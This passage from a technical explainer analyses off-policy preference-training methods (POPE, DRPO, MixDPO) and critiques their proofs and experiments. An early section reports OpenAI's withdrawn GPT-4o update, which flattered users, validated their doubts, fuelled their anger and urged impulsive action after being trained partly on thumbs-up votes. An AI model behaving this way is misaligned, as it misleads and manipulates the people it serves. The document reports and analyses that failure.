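Finally, a vote may not measure what the developer wants to improve. A "helpful" vote on a film review can mean that the voter found the review informative, found it funny, or agreed with it. People who disagree about a film may therefore seem to disagree about what makes a good review. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer is similarly ambiguous, and users give it before they have acted on the answer.

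### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

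The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change, including the use of votes, "may have played a part". Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback.

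Better off-policy estimates would not have prevented this. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users. This feedback was on the target policy itself, so it needed no reweighting, and it suggested that people liked the update. A perfect estimate from an old log would have predicted the same approval. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response.

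Disagreement between people may also have mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Pooled votes can't separate users who wanted encouragement from those who needed to hear that they were wrong, and the same person can be in either group at different times. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

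## How can a model be trained directly on an off-policy estimate?

An off-policy estimate is a formula that contains the target policy's probabilities, so a developer can change the model to make the estimate larger. Bhargava and colleagues do this with each of their estimators by maximising

$$\hat V(\pi) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near the logging policy. With IPS, each training step raises the probability of logged responses in proportion to their weights and feedback. With the direct method, the model generates a fresh response at each step, and training raises that response's probability in proportion to its predicted feedback. The doubly robust version does both, using the log to correct the predictions.

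Optimising an estimate is riskier than computing it. IPS with correct weights is right on average for any policy chosen in advance. But chance errors in the log usually inflate the estimate of whichever policy scores highest, so that estimate is too high on average. The KL penalty limits how far training can exploit these errors. In Bhargava and colleagues' synthetic optimisation tests, DPO was among the best methods throughout and SetDR came second. Everyone in those tests shared one utility, which suits DPO.

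### POPE's objective and its gradient

Huang and colleagues' POPE framework starts from a prompt $x$ with $K$ logged responses $a_1, \dots, a_K$. Each response has feedback $\eta_i$, such as its number of helpful votes, and the collaborative utility of the whole set $S$ is the sum $\sum_i \eta_i$. A second term rewards diversity through the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log \pi(a \mid x)$, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. For two responses, entropy is 0.69 if the policy gives both equally often and 0.33 if it gives one of them 90% of the time.

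The IPS estimates of the two terms are

$$\hat V_{\text{cu}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{\pi(S \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{div}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x)},$$

where the outer sums run over the $n$ prompts in the log and $w_i$ is the weight of a single response. The utility estimate uses one weight for the whole set. For training, Huang and colleagues replace it with the separate weights and maximise

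$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\big[\eta_i - \log \pi(a_i \mid x)\big].$$

To find the gradient, take one response and drop the indices. The logging probability is fixed and $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so $\nabla w = w\,\nabla \log \pi$. The votes do not depend on the model, so their gradient is zero. The product rule then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla\big[w\,(\eta - \log \pi)\big] &= (\eta - \log \pi)\,\nabla w + w\,\nabla(\eta - \log \pi) \\
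&= w\,(\eta - \log \pi)\,\nabla \log \pi - w\,\nabla \log \pi \\
&= w\,(\eta - \log \pi - 1)\,\nabla \log \pi.
\end{aligned}$$

The full gradient is the sum of these terms over all responses, divided by the number of prompts.

Training raises a response's probability when the bracket is positive. For a response without votes, the bracket is positive when $\pi$ is below $1/e$, or about 0.37. Suppose the model gives two reviews a score of 0.2 each. The bracket is 1.61 for a review with one vote and 0.61 for a review with none, so training raises both. If the log covered every possible response, raising some would lower others, because probabilities add up to one. But a real log has only a few reviews per prompt, and all of them can gain probability from text that nobody has written or rated. In this respect, POPE resembles SFT on every logged review, with a stronger push for reviews that have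 more votes. Its objective also has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

### Checking POPE's theory

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues is meant to justify the switch to separate weights. It states that $\hat V_{\text{cu}} + \hat V_{\text{div}}$ is at least $J(\pi)$. The diversity terms are identical on both sides, so for each prompt the claim comes down to

$$\frac{\pi(S \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\eta_i.$$

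Whether this is true depends on what $\pi(S \mid x)$ means, and the paper uses two incompatible versions. The definition rescales the response probabilities to sum to one over all candidates, then adds up those in the set. This gives the chance that a single draw lands in the set, not the chance of drawing the whole set. With three candidates at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the definition gives the first two a joint probability of 0.6, but a model that draws two responses without replacement gets that pair only 16% of the time. In their proof, Huang and colleagues instead replace the ratio with the product of the separate weights. Bhargava and colleagues had already defined set probabilities correctly.

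With the sum, the inequality can fail. Suppose responses A and B have feedback of 0.6 and 0.4. The old policy gives each half the time and the new one gives A 90% of the time, so their weights are 1.8 and 0.2. If the set contains both responses, its probability is 1 under either policy, and the left-hand side is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. The right-hand side should be a lower bound on this, but it is $1.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 1.16$.

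The product does better, but only on average over many sets. The table shows what happens when the old policy draws two responses independently:

| Responses drawn | How often | Product of weights | Total feedback × product | Feedback with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25% | 3.24 | 3.89 | 2.16 |
| A and B | 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| B and B | 25% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

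The averages match for a general reason. A correct importance weight averages 1 under the logging policy. If the draws are independent, the weights of the other responses therefore drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{j} w_j \sum_{i}\eta_i\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i\,\eta_i]\prod_{j \ne i}\mathbb{E}[w_j] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i\,\eta_i].$$

So the claimed inequality is an equality. The proof applies Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function with the function of the average, to a linear function, for which the two are equal. A second argument in the proof uses logarithms to bound the left-hand side from below, but omits the step from that bound to the right-hand side.

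POPE's weights do not average 1, because they come from length-normalised scores. If all responses have the same length, each weight is a root of the true weight. The average of a root is at most the root of the average, so the weights average at most 1. If votes are also never negative, the left-hand side is on average no larger than the right, so the inequality is in the wrong direction.

The paper also omits the minus sign when it first defines the diversity reward, as $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of a response. Under this definition, an even split between two responses scores −0.69 and a 90/10 split scores −0.33, so it would reward a policy for concentrating on one response. The estimate and the gradient have the right sign, so training still encourages variety.

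The theorem bounds the estimators' value, although the abstract and conclusion describe it as a lower bound on their variance. A lower bound on variance would be of little use, since it would only guarantee that the estimate is at least that noisy.

Lower variance is nevertheless the best argument for separate weights. Suppose a prompt has five responses with one vote each, and each weight has a variance of 1. The weighted total averages 5 with either method, but its variance is 775 when the weights are multiplied together and 5 when they are kept separate. A developer could use this argument to defend POPE's training objective without the theorem.

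### What POPE's ideal policy would do

Suppose that the probabilities are exact and that the log is unlimited and covers every response. For each prompt, POPE would then maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\eta(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative has to be the same for every response at the maximum. This means that $\eta(x,y) - \log\pi(y \mid x)$ is constant, and therefore

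$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\eta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\eta(x,y')}}.$$

Huang and colleagues write that maximising the utility term matches the policy's frequencies to the distribution of human feedback. On its own, that term would make the model always give the response with the most votes. With the entropy term added, the frequencies follow the exponential of the votes, which is not the same as their shares. The table shows the ideal policy for three responses with vote shares of 60%, 40% and 0%:

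| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Policy if feedback is 0.6, 0.4 and 0 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Policy if feedback is 6, 4 and 0 votes | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Policy if feedback is 60, 40 and 0 votes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

With vote shares as feedback, response 3 gets a probability of 23% even though nobody chose it. Any further response without votes would get the same probability as response 3. If there were 1,000 such responses, together they would have 99.7% of the probability.

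The scale of the votes matters because the objective has no coefficient that balances utility against diversity, so the unit of feedback sets that balance by accident. With raw counts, the variety of the model's output depends on the number of voters. If a film's two reviews had 3 and 2 votes, the model would give the leading one 73% of the time. If they had 30 and 20 votes, it would almost always give the leading one, although readers were just as divided.

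One fix would be to use the logarithm of the vote count as the feedback. Since $e^{\log v} = v$, the ideal policy would then reproduce the vote shares and give zero probability to responses without votes. The entropy bonus of Xiao and colleagues leads to the same exponential formula, but it reproduces a 60/40 split without this change, because a Bradley–Terry fit already gives the two responses a logarithmic score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$.

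### Does POPE escape a single utility?

The feedback $\eta(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the person or group, so POPE's objective has one utility for everybody. The entropy term keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Up to a constant, this term is the negative KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so POPE's ideal policy is the one that RLHF would find with votes as the score, a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$.

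In the running example, with vote shares as feedback, everyone would get A 55% of the time. That is much more even than the 98% from DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, which benefits group 2. But the evenness comes from the entropy term, not from anything in the log about group 2. The model would give the same split if the 60/40 vote came from undecided people, and it would still give B 27% of the time if everyone voted for A.

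Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating variety as evidence of pluralism. A model can be varied because people really disagree or because it is uncertain for no good reason, and when people strongly agree, a narrow range of answers can be entirely appropriate. They suggest reporting two figures for a model that is supposed to present a range of views:

- Coverage is the share of the views people support that the model presents.
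- Validity is the share of the views the model presents that people support.

A model that gives all three responses in the table has 100% coverage, since it includes both supported responses, but only 67% validity. POPE's entropy term favours coverage no matter how much validity falls, and only the votes counteract this.

There is still a reasonable case for spreading probability across responses. Review logs rarely show who cast which votes, so methods that look for groups usually lack the data they need. Spreading probability is a simple way to reduce the risk of ignoring a minority. It protects people who want one of the logged responses, but it cannot favour a response with few votes that matters greatly to the people who chose it.

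### DRPO's estimator for pairs

Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, uses ordinary comparisons and does not need the Bradley–Terry model. Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. This can be any function, so it can even represent majorities that go in circles. Xu and colleagues score a policy by its total preference, which is the chance that its response beats one from the logging policy:

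$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_0}\big[g(x,y,y')\big].$$

A value of 0.5 means that people like the new policy no more than the old one.

In the worked case, the old model gives A 80% of the time and the new model gives it 20% of the time. Suppose the log now holds comparisons, and A beats B in 60% of them. Against a random response from the old model, A wins $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 52\%$ of the time and B wins 42%. The new model's total preference is therefore $0.2 \times 0.52 + 0.8 \times 0.42 = 0.44$.

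The direct method fits a preference model $\hat g$ and uses it to compare the new model's responses with the logged ones. Importance sampling needs no such model. Its estimate is half the average weight of the winning responses, since a response that the new policy favours should count for more when it wins. DRPO combines the two:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1 - w_2)\,\big(z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big)\Big\}.$$

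The first part is the direct method. In the second, $z - \hat g$ measures how much better $y_1$ did than the preference model predicted. This difference counts in favour of $y_1$ in proportion to the weight of $y_1$, and against $y_2$ in proportion to the weight of $y_2$.

The earlier argument for double robustness still applies. If the preference model is correct, its errors average to zero, so the correction does too. If the weights are correct, the correction cancels the direct method's error on average. With pairs, the second case also requires that the probabilities $\hat g$ gives for the two orderings of a pair sum to one.

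The table applies this to 1,000 pairs that follow the expected frequencies exactly. The wrong logging probabilities make A and B equally likely under the old model, and the wrong preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

| Estimator | Correct logging probabilities | Wrong logging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, wrong preference model | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Importance sampling | 0.440 | 0.301 |
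| Doubly robust, correct preference model | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Doubly robust, wrong preference model | 0.440 | 0.481 |

The formula assumes that both responses in a pair were drawn independently from the same logging policy, which is not the case if someone selected the pairs for contrast. If the logging probabilities are unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating them by running SFT on both responses of each pair.

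### Training with DRPO

DRPO maximises $\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi)$ minus the usual KL penalty. At each step, the model generates a few new responses to a prompt (two or three in the experiments). Training makes these responses more probable to the extent that the preference model favours them over the logged ones. DRPO therefore needs no new human labels, but unlike POPE, it learns from newly generated text as well as logged text.

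The correction adjusts the probabilities that the language model gives to the logged responses. If the preference model gave $y_1$ a 90% chance of winning and it won, the surprise is 0.1, so the correction raises the language model's probability of $y_1$ only slightly. If $y_1$ lost, the surprise is −0.9, so the correction lowers that probability much more. Labels that the preference model predicted well have little further effect because it already accounts for them.

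Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 to keep training stable, which removes part of the double robustness. In the worked case, clipping lowers B's weight from 4 to 2.5, and the estimate with the wrong preference model rises from 0.440 to 0.464 even though the logging probabilities are right. If the model being trained gives each token a probability 1% higher than the logging probability, a response's weight passes the 2.5 cap after 92 tokens.

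### Error bounds beside PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues proved that, if the weights are bounded, the evaluation error depends on the product of the relative error in the logging probabilities, $e_\pi$, and the error in the preference model, $e_g$. If that product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the estimator becomes as precise as any regular estimator can be. Each error can therefore shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For example, if both shrink like $n^{-0.3}$, each is still about 0.06 with 10,000 pairs, but their product is 0.004, smaller than the sampling error of around 0.01.

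They also compared training with DRPO to training with DPO and with RLHF based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy against a reward model. This comparison does assume that Bradley–Terry holds. The table gives upper bounds on how far each trained policy falls short of the best average reward, omitting constants and a smaller term. Here $e_r$ is the error in the reward model, $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, and $c$ is a positive constant.

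| Method | Upper bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + e_\pi\, e_r$ |
| PPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta} + \beta^{-1}\sqrt{v/n} + e_\pi$ |

If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.01 for DRPO and 0.1 for PPO and DPO. A bad reward model is enough to make this term large for PPO, and a bad reference policy is enough for DPO, but the term is large for DRPO only if both are bad. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the DRPO bound has the same form, with $e_g$ in place of $e_r$ and the shortfall measured in total preference.

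However, a product is smaller than both of its factors only if both are below 1, and $e_\pi$, the relative error in the probability of a whole response, can be well above 1. If the estimated probability of each token is typically off by 10%, independently of the others, $e_\pi$ is about 12 for a 500-token response. With $e_r = 0.1$, DRPO's last term, the product, is then 1.2, compared with 0.1 for PPO. The appendix also multiplies this product by the largest possible importance weight, which the main text treats as a constant.

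The DPO bound isn't quite comparable either. It requires that the reference policy give every response a fixed minimum probability, and that the best response beat the runner-up by a fixed margin on every prompt. Because there are so many possible long responses, the minimum probability would be tiny, and the bound grows as that minimum shrinks. So the table shows how errors enter each method, but not which method will do better on real text.

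### The IMDb test

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on a task where they could calculate the right answer. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-Neo 125M on IMDb film reviews and had it write pairs of completions from the first five words of reviews. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each completion was, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the scores into random preference labels. They then trained a second model on those labels with DPO. They generated fresh completions from both models and found that the second model's total preference was 0.681.

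They estimated this number from the log in 500 simulations, using four versions of the estimator that combined a correct or wrong preference model with a correct or wrong logging policy. The correct preference model was the classifier that had produced the labels, and the wrong one returned random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct logging policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error was much larger than when either or both were correct, and it barely improved beyond 800 pairs. With both correct, the mean squared error was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

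A repeat with Qwen2.5-7B gives a more detailed picture. The table shows the typical error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Version | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Only the logging policy correct | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Only the preference model correct | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
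| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

If the error were due only to chance, six times as many pairs would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. With only the preference model correct, the error fell by a factor of 2.8, as the theory predicts. With only the logging policy correct, it fell from 0.158 to 0.129 and then stopped improving, probably because the researchers clipped the weights at 100 in this version, which leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. An error of 0.129 is large because the small model's true value was only 0.181 above 0.5, the value that means no improvement.

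The test supports the half of the double robustness claim that relies on a perfect preference model better than it supports the other half. Real preference models fall somewhere between perfect and random, and the test does not cover that range. It also involves no disagreement, because a single classifier supplied every label and the only noise was the kind that Bradley–Terry assumes.

### Still an average win rate

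Dropping Bradley–Terry removes an assumption about how preferences relate to each other, but DRPO still averages over people, since $g$ is the preference of a randomly chosen annotator. Xu and colleagues note that DRPO has the same objective as IPO when data are unlimited, so it too follows the Borda ranking. Their method improves the accuracy of the estimate, but even with a perfect estimate in the earlier three-response example, DRPO would still rank response 2, with an average utility of 2.8, above response 1, with 6.

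In the worked case, A's total preference is 0.52 and B's is 0.42. With the old model as the reference and $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in the experiments, exact optimisation would raise A's share from 80% to 98%, even though B has the higher average utility.

If the log records groups, a developer could estimate total preference separately for each group and maximise the lowest. But total preference measures success against the old model, so this rule would keep the old model's mix exactly as it was. If A's share rises above 80%, group 2 prefers the old model, and if it falls below 80%, group 1 does. The rule would also preserve the old mix if the old model had given A 10% of the time.

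## Do these methods beat SFT and DPO?

A method with better theory can still produce a worse model than a simpler method, so developers also need to compare the trained models. On real reviews, POPE beat SFT in every comparison but beat DPO only with some models. DRPO beat DPO at summarising posts, but in dialogue the result depended on DRPO's preference model. Gains have also been reported for modified versions of DPO. In most of these tests, however, the new method had information or computation that the baselines did not.

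### POPE on synthetic prompts

Huang and colleagues began with 500 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset that ask for a description of something. GPT-4o wrote several reference answers to each prompt in different styles: academic, conversational, bullet points, poetic and humorous. The researchers then compared embeddings of the trained model's responses with embeddings of the references. They used three scores:

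- The PL-Score is the average similarity between responses and references, with each reference weighted by its share of votes.
- Pluralistic coverage is the share of references that at least one response matches with a similarity above 0.8.
- Distributional alignment measures how evenly the responses resemble the different references.

| | PL-Score | Coverage | Distributional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
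| Untouched model | 0.659 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| SFT | 0.658 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| DPO | 0.653 | 0.469 | 0.545 |
| POPE | 0.684 | 0.551 | 0.576 |

POPE scored highest on all three, and the model with no further training came second. SFT and DPO both lowered every score, so a method could beat them here without improving the model.

All four coverage figures are whole multiples of 1/147, which suggests that the evaluation used 147 references. If so, POPE matched 81 of them and the untouched model matched 74. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as significant at the 5% level but do not name the statistical test. In a standard paired test, a difference of seven would be significant at that level only if POPE missed at most one reference that the untouched model had matched.

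Distributional alignment has a misleading name. With $s_{jk}$ as the similarity between response $j$ and reference $k$, the score is the entropy of the shares

$$p_k \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{0.5}\sum_j s_{jk}\Big),$$

divided by its largest possible value. Votes do not enter the formula. If one reference had 90% of the votes and another had 10%, shares that matched this split would score 0.47, while an even split would score 1. The score also depends on how many responses the model writes, because the formula adds up the similarities instead of averaging them. With an average similarity of 0.7 to one reference and 0.6 to the other, a single response scores 0.99 and ten responses score 0.53.

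The test also contains no disagreement between people. A model can raise its coverage by answering in verse as well as in bullet points, even if every answer expresses the same view. GPT-4o also compared sets of 50 responses from two models at a time and chose the more helpful and diverse set. It chose POPE's set more often than SFT's or DPO's, with many ties. This is weak support for POPE, because GPT-4o had also written the references and was asked to favor the diversity that POPE's objective rewards.

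### POPE on real reviews

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion). Huang and colleagues trained them on Reddit film reviews and tested them on Reddit and on Amazon reviews of films, music and video games.

Their helpfulness score is the average similarity between the model's review and people's reviews, weighted by votes. Relevance is the similarity between the model's review and the item's description, so a model could get a perfect relevance score by copying the description. The table gives helpfulness first and relevance second, both multiplied by 100.

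| Model and test reviews | Untouched | SFT | DPO | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Amazon films | 29.2 / 57.7 | 21.8 / 38.7 | 28.9 / 57.6 | 25.5 / 48.4 |
| Llama 3, Reddit films | 23.8 / 55.6 | 19.2 / 33.3 | 24.0 / 55.9 | 23.2 / 58.3 |
| Llama 3, music | 36.9 / 66.3 | 25.7 / 43.4 | 36.9 / 66.5 | 33.8 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3, games | 34.9 / 65.8 | 23.1 / 41.2 | 34.6 / 65.5 | 32.5 / 59.6 |
| Qwen3, Amazon films | 26.7 / 49.4 | 27.5 / 40.7 | 26.9 / 60.8 | 28.7 / 50.2 |
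| Qwen3, Reddit films | 25.4 / 63.0 | 23.0 / 44.6 | 25.4 / 63.4 | 25.1 / 69.5 |
| Qwen3, music | 32.5 / 58.9 | 33.0 / 56.0 | 32.8 / 59.4 | 34.2 / 60.9 |
| Qwen3, games | 29.6 / 55.6 | 8.6 / 51.2 | 29.7 / 56.0 | 31.6 / 58.4 |
| Phi-3.5, Amazon films | 25.9 / 59.0 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 27.0 / 49.0 | 29.5 / 67.5 |
| Phi-3.5, Reddit films | 23.1 / 60.4 | 20.3 / 50.7 | 23.3 / 60.4 | 24.8 / 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5, music | 38.9 / 73.2 | 37.8 / 58.9 | 38.9 / 73.4 | 41.5 / 78.6 |
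| Phi-3.5, games | 35.4 / 70.7 | 35.0 / 60.1 | 35.6 / 70.8 | 38.3 / 76.9 |

POPE beat SFT on both helpfulness and relevance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It beat DPO on helpfulness in seven of them, four with Phi-3.5 and three with Qwen3. With Llama 3, it scored lower than DPO on helpfulness on all four datasets and on relevance on three. On Amazon films, Llama 3's helpfulness fell from 29.17 with DPO to 25.54 with POPE, and its relevance fell from 57.71 to 48.38, but the paper's text describes both changes as increases.

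The results for variety are more consistent. Compared with the untouched model, POPE raised Distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are different from one another, in every row, and SFT lowered it in every row. With Phi-3.5 on music reviews, POPE raised it from 39.8% to 46.9%.

DPO's scores on Amazon films look as if the rows for Qwen3 and Phi-3.5 were swapped. DPO with Qwen3 scores almost the same as the untouched Phi-3.5, and DPO with Phi-3.5 almost the same as the untouched Qwen3. If the rows were corrected, POPE would beat DPO on relevance with Qwen3 as well. In the other ten rows, DPO's helpfulness is within 0.4 points of the untouched model's. A DPO run that changes the model so little may have used too small a learning rate or too few steps, in which case the comparison mostly shows how POPE differs from no training. Huang and colleagues say they tuned the baselines carefully, but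 they don't give $\beta$ or the length of training.

On the review datasets, POPE's coverage was 10% to 20% higher in relative terms than that of SFT and DPO, for Llama 3 and Phi-3.5. This comparison leaves out the original model without further training, which was the strongest alternative to POPE on the synthetic prompts.

None of the similarity scores measures factual accuracy. In one example, the task is to review a box set of the sixth season of *SpongeBob SquarePants*. POPE's review lists the show's original pilot among the contents and calls a feature film an episode. Huang and colleagues prefer this review to the other methods' reviews for being more complete.

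### Estimated value as evidence

Huang and colleagues also report each model's estimated value under POPE's own formula. POPE had the highest value in 11 of 12 comparisons across all the datasets. The exception was Qwen3 on music, where POPE's value was 0.418 and both DPO and the untouched model had 0.425. Huang and colleagues wrongly write that POPE had the highest value for all three models on music and games.

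That record is weak evidence of the reviews' quality, because POPE trains the model to increase the estimated value. Training can do this by making the logged reviews more probable, even if the model's own reviews don't improve. With Llama 3, the estimated value rose on all four datasets while helpfulness fell on all four. The largest rise, from 0.417 to 0.851, was on Reddit, the source of the training data. An estimate like this can help a developer choose between models that weren't trained to increase it, but the developer needs another measure once a method has optimised it.

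The baselines also learned from less of the log. For a film with ten reviews, POPE would train on all ten and their vote counts, while DPO would train on two and SFT on one. POPE's greater variety could come from the extra reviews, its entropy term or its importance weights, and the experiments do not separate these three causes.

### DRPO on summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues compared DRPO with PPO, DPO and seven methods related to DPO. They tested two versions of DRPO, one with a Bradley–Terry preference model and one with a general preference model that does not assume Bradley–Terry. The models summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and replied to prompts from HH. GPT-4o judged which of two models gave the better response.

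On TL;DR, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO. The table gives the Bradley–Terry version's win rate against the other methods. The first three methods listed are variants of DPO that account for wrong labels.

| Rival | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

The win rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a test on 200 prompts. The margin of error would then be about 7 points, so the lead over ORPO is barely distinguishable from a tie.

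The reference model for this task was trained on a filtered part of the data, so it did not match the policy that generated the logged data. Xu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch hurt DPO and its variants, while DRPO could still rely on its preference model. This is plausible for DPO but does not explain every result. Neither ORPO nor CPO uses a reference model, yet ORPO was DRPO's closest rival and CPO was one of the weakest methods. IPO and DRPO also have the same objective when data are unlimited, so DRPO's 98.5% win rate against IPO suggests that one of them trained badly, perhaps because of its settings.

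On HH, the version of DRPO with the general preference model did best. The Bradley–Terry version beat PPO 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO. Both versions use the same doubly robust correction, so the advantage over DPO on this task seems to depend on the better preference model. On general instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, DRPO did about as well as the three DPO variants that allow for wrong labels, and better than the others. A developer worried mainly about noisy labels could therefore try one of these variants first, since they are simpler to run.

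The comparison with DPO is also uneven because DRPO generated new responses during training and scored them with a separate preference model, while DPO learned only from the logged pairs. PPO is a fairer comparison in this respect because it also generates responses and uses a reward model.

GPT-4o's verdicts cannot show whether DRPO serves people who disagree. Suppose, in the running example, that one policy always gives A and another gives A 60% of the time. If ties count as half a win, a judge who shares the majority's taste would give the first policy a win rate of 70%. If the people judged instead, its win rate would be 54%, and the second policy would have the higher average utility.

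### DPO against purpose-built estimators

Bhargava and colleagues measured success by how often the model's first response is the person's favourite. Their estimators were designed to estimate this quantity, so the test gave them a better chance than most log-based methods get. They trained simple policies on three synthetic problems with seven possible responses and 1,000 records each. In two problems, the logging policy chose uniformly and each list held two or four responses. In the third, the lists held two responses and the logging policy was already good.

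DPO was still among the best methods, although it optimises a different quantity. The direct method sometimes beat RLHF. The setup favoured DPO because everyone shared a single utility, and because the policies had the same mathematical form as the true utilities, so DPO could represent the best answer exactly. The researchers plotted only one training run for each problem, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Even so, the results suggest that the best estimator of a policy's value need not be the best training objective. An estimator has to be accurate for a given policy, while training also requires gradients stable enough to follow.

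### MixDPO: preferences of varying strength

One way to allow for differences between people is to keep DPO's data and change its assumption about how people choose. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed number $\beta$ in the DPO loss with a random one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big].$$

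A larger $\beta$ represents someone who distinguishes more sharply between responses. Training fits the distribution $p(\beta)$ along with the policy. Training time increased by about 2% with a log-normal distribution, which requires 16 random draws per update, and by about 10% with a gamma distribution, which has an exact formula.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.19 with equal probability, so that its average is the usual 0.1. If the policy favours the rejected response so strongly that DPO gives the recorded choice a probability of 12%, MixDPO gives it 24%, because the label could come from someone with a weak preference. The pair's gradient is then about a sixth as large as under DPO.

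This protects the policy from mistaken labels, but it may also reduce the influence of minorities, whose labels often contradict what the policy has learned from everyone else. Since $\beta$ is always positive, every simulated person leans towards the same response. In the running example, MixDPO would treat group 2's preference for B as the noisy choices of people who lean towards A. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the method models differences in the strength of preferences, not in their direction.

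The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, trained on PRISM, Community Alignment and HH. For each dataset, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' responses to 425 prompts with those of the same models after SFT alone.

| Win rate against SFT | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
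| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version beat DPO in all six rows, though by only 0.1 points in one. The gamma version had the largest gains, 11.8 points on Community Alignment and 11.2 points on PRISM, both with Pythia. But it did much worse than DPO on HH. On Community Alignment with Pythia, SFT beat all three preference methods.

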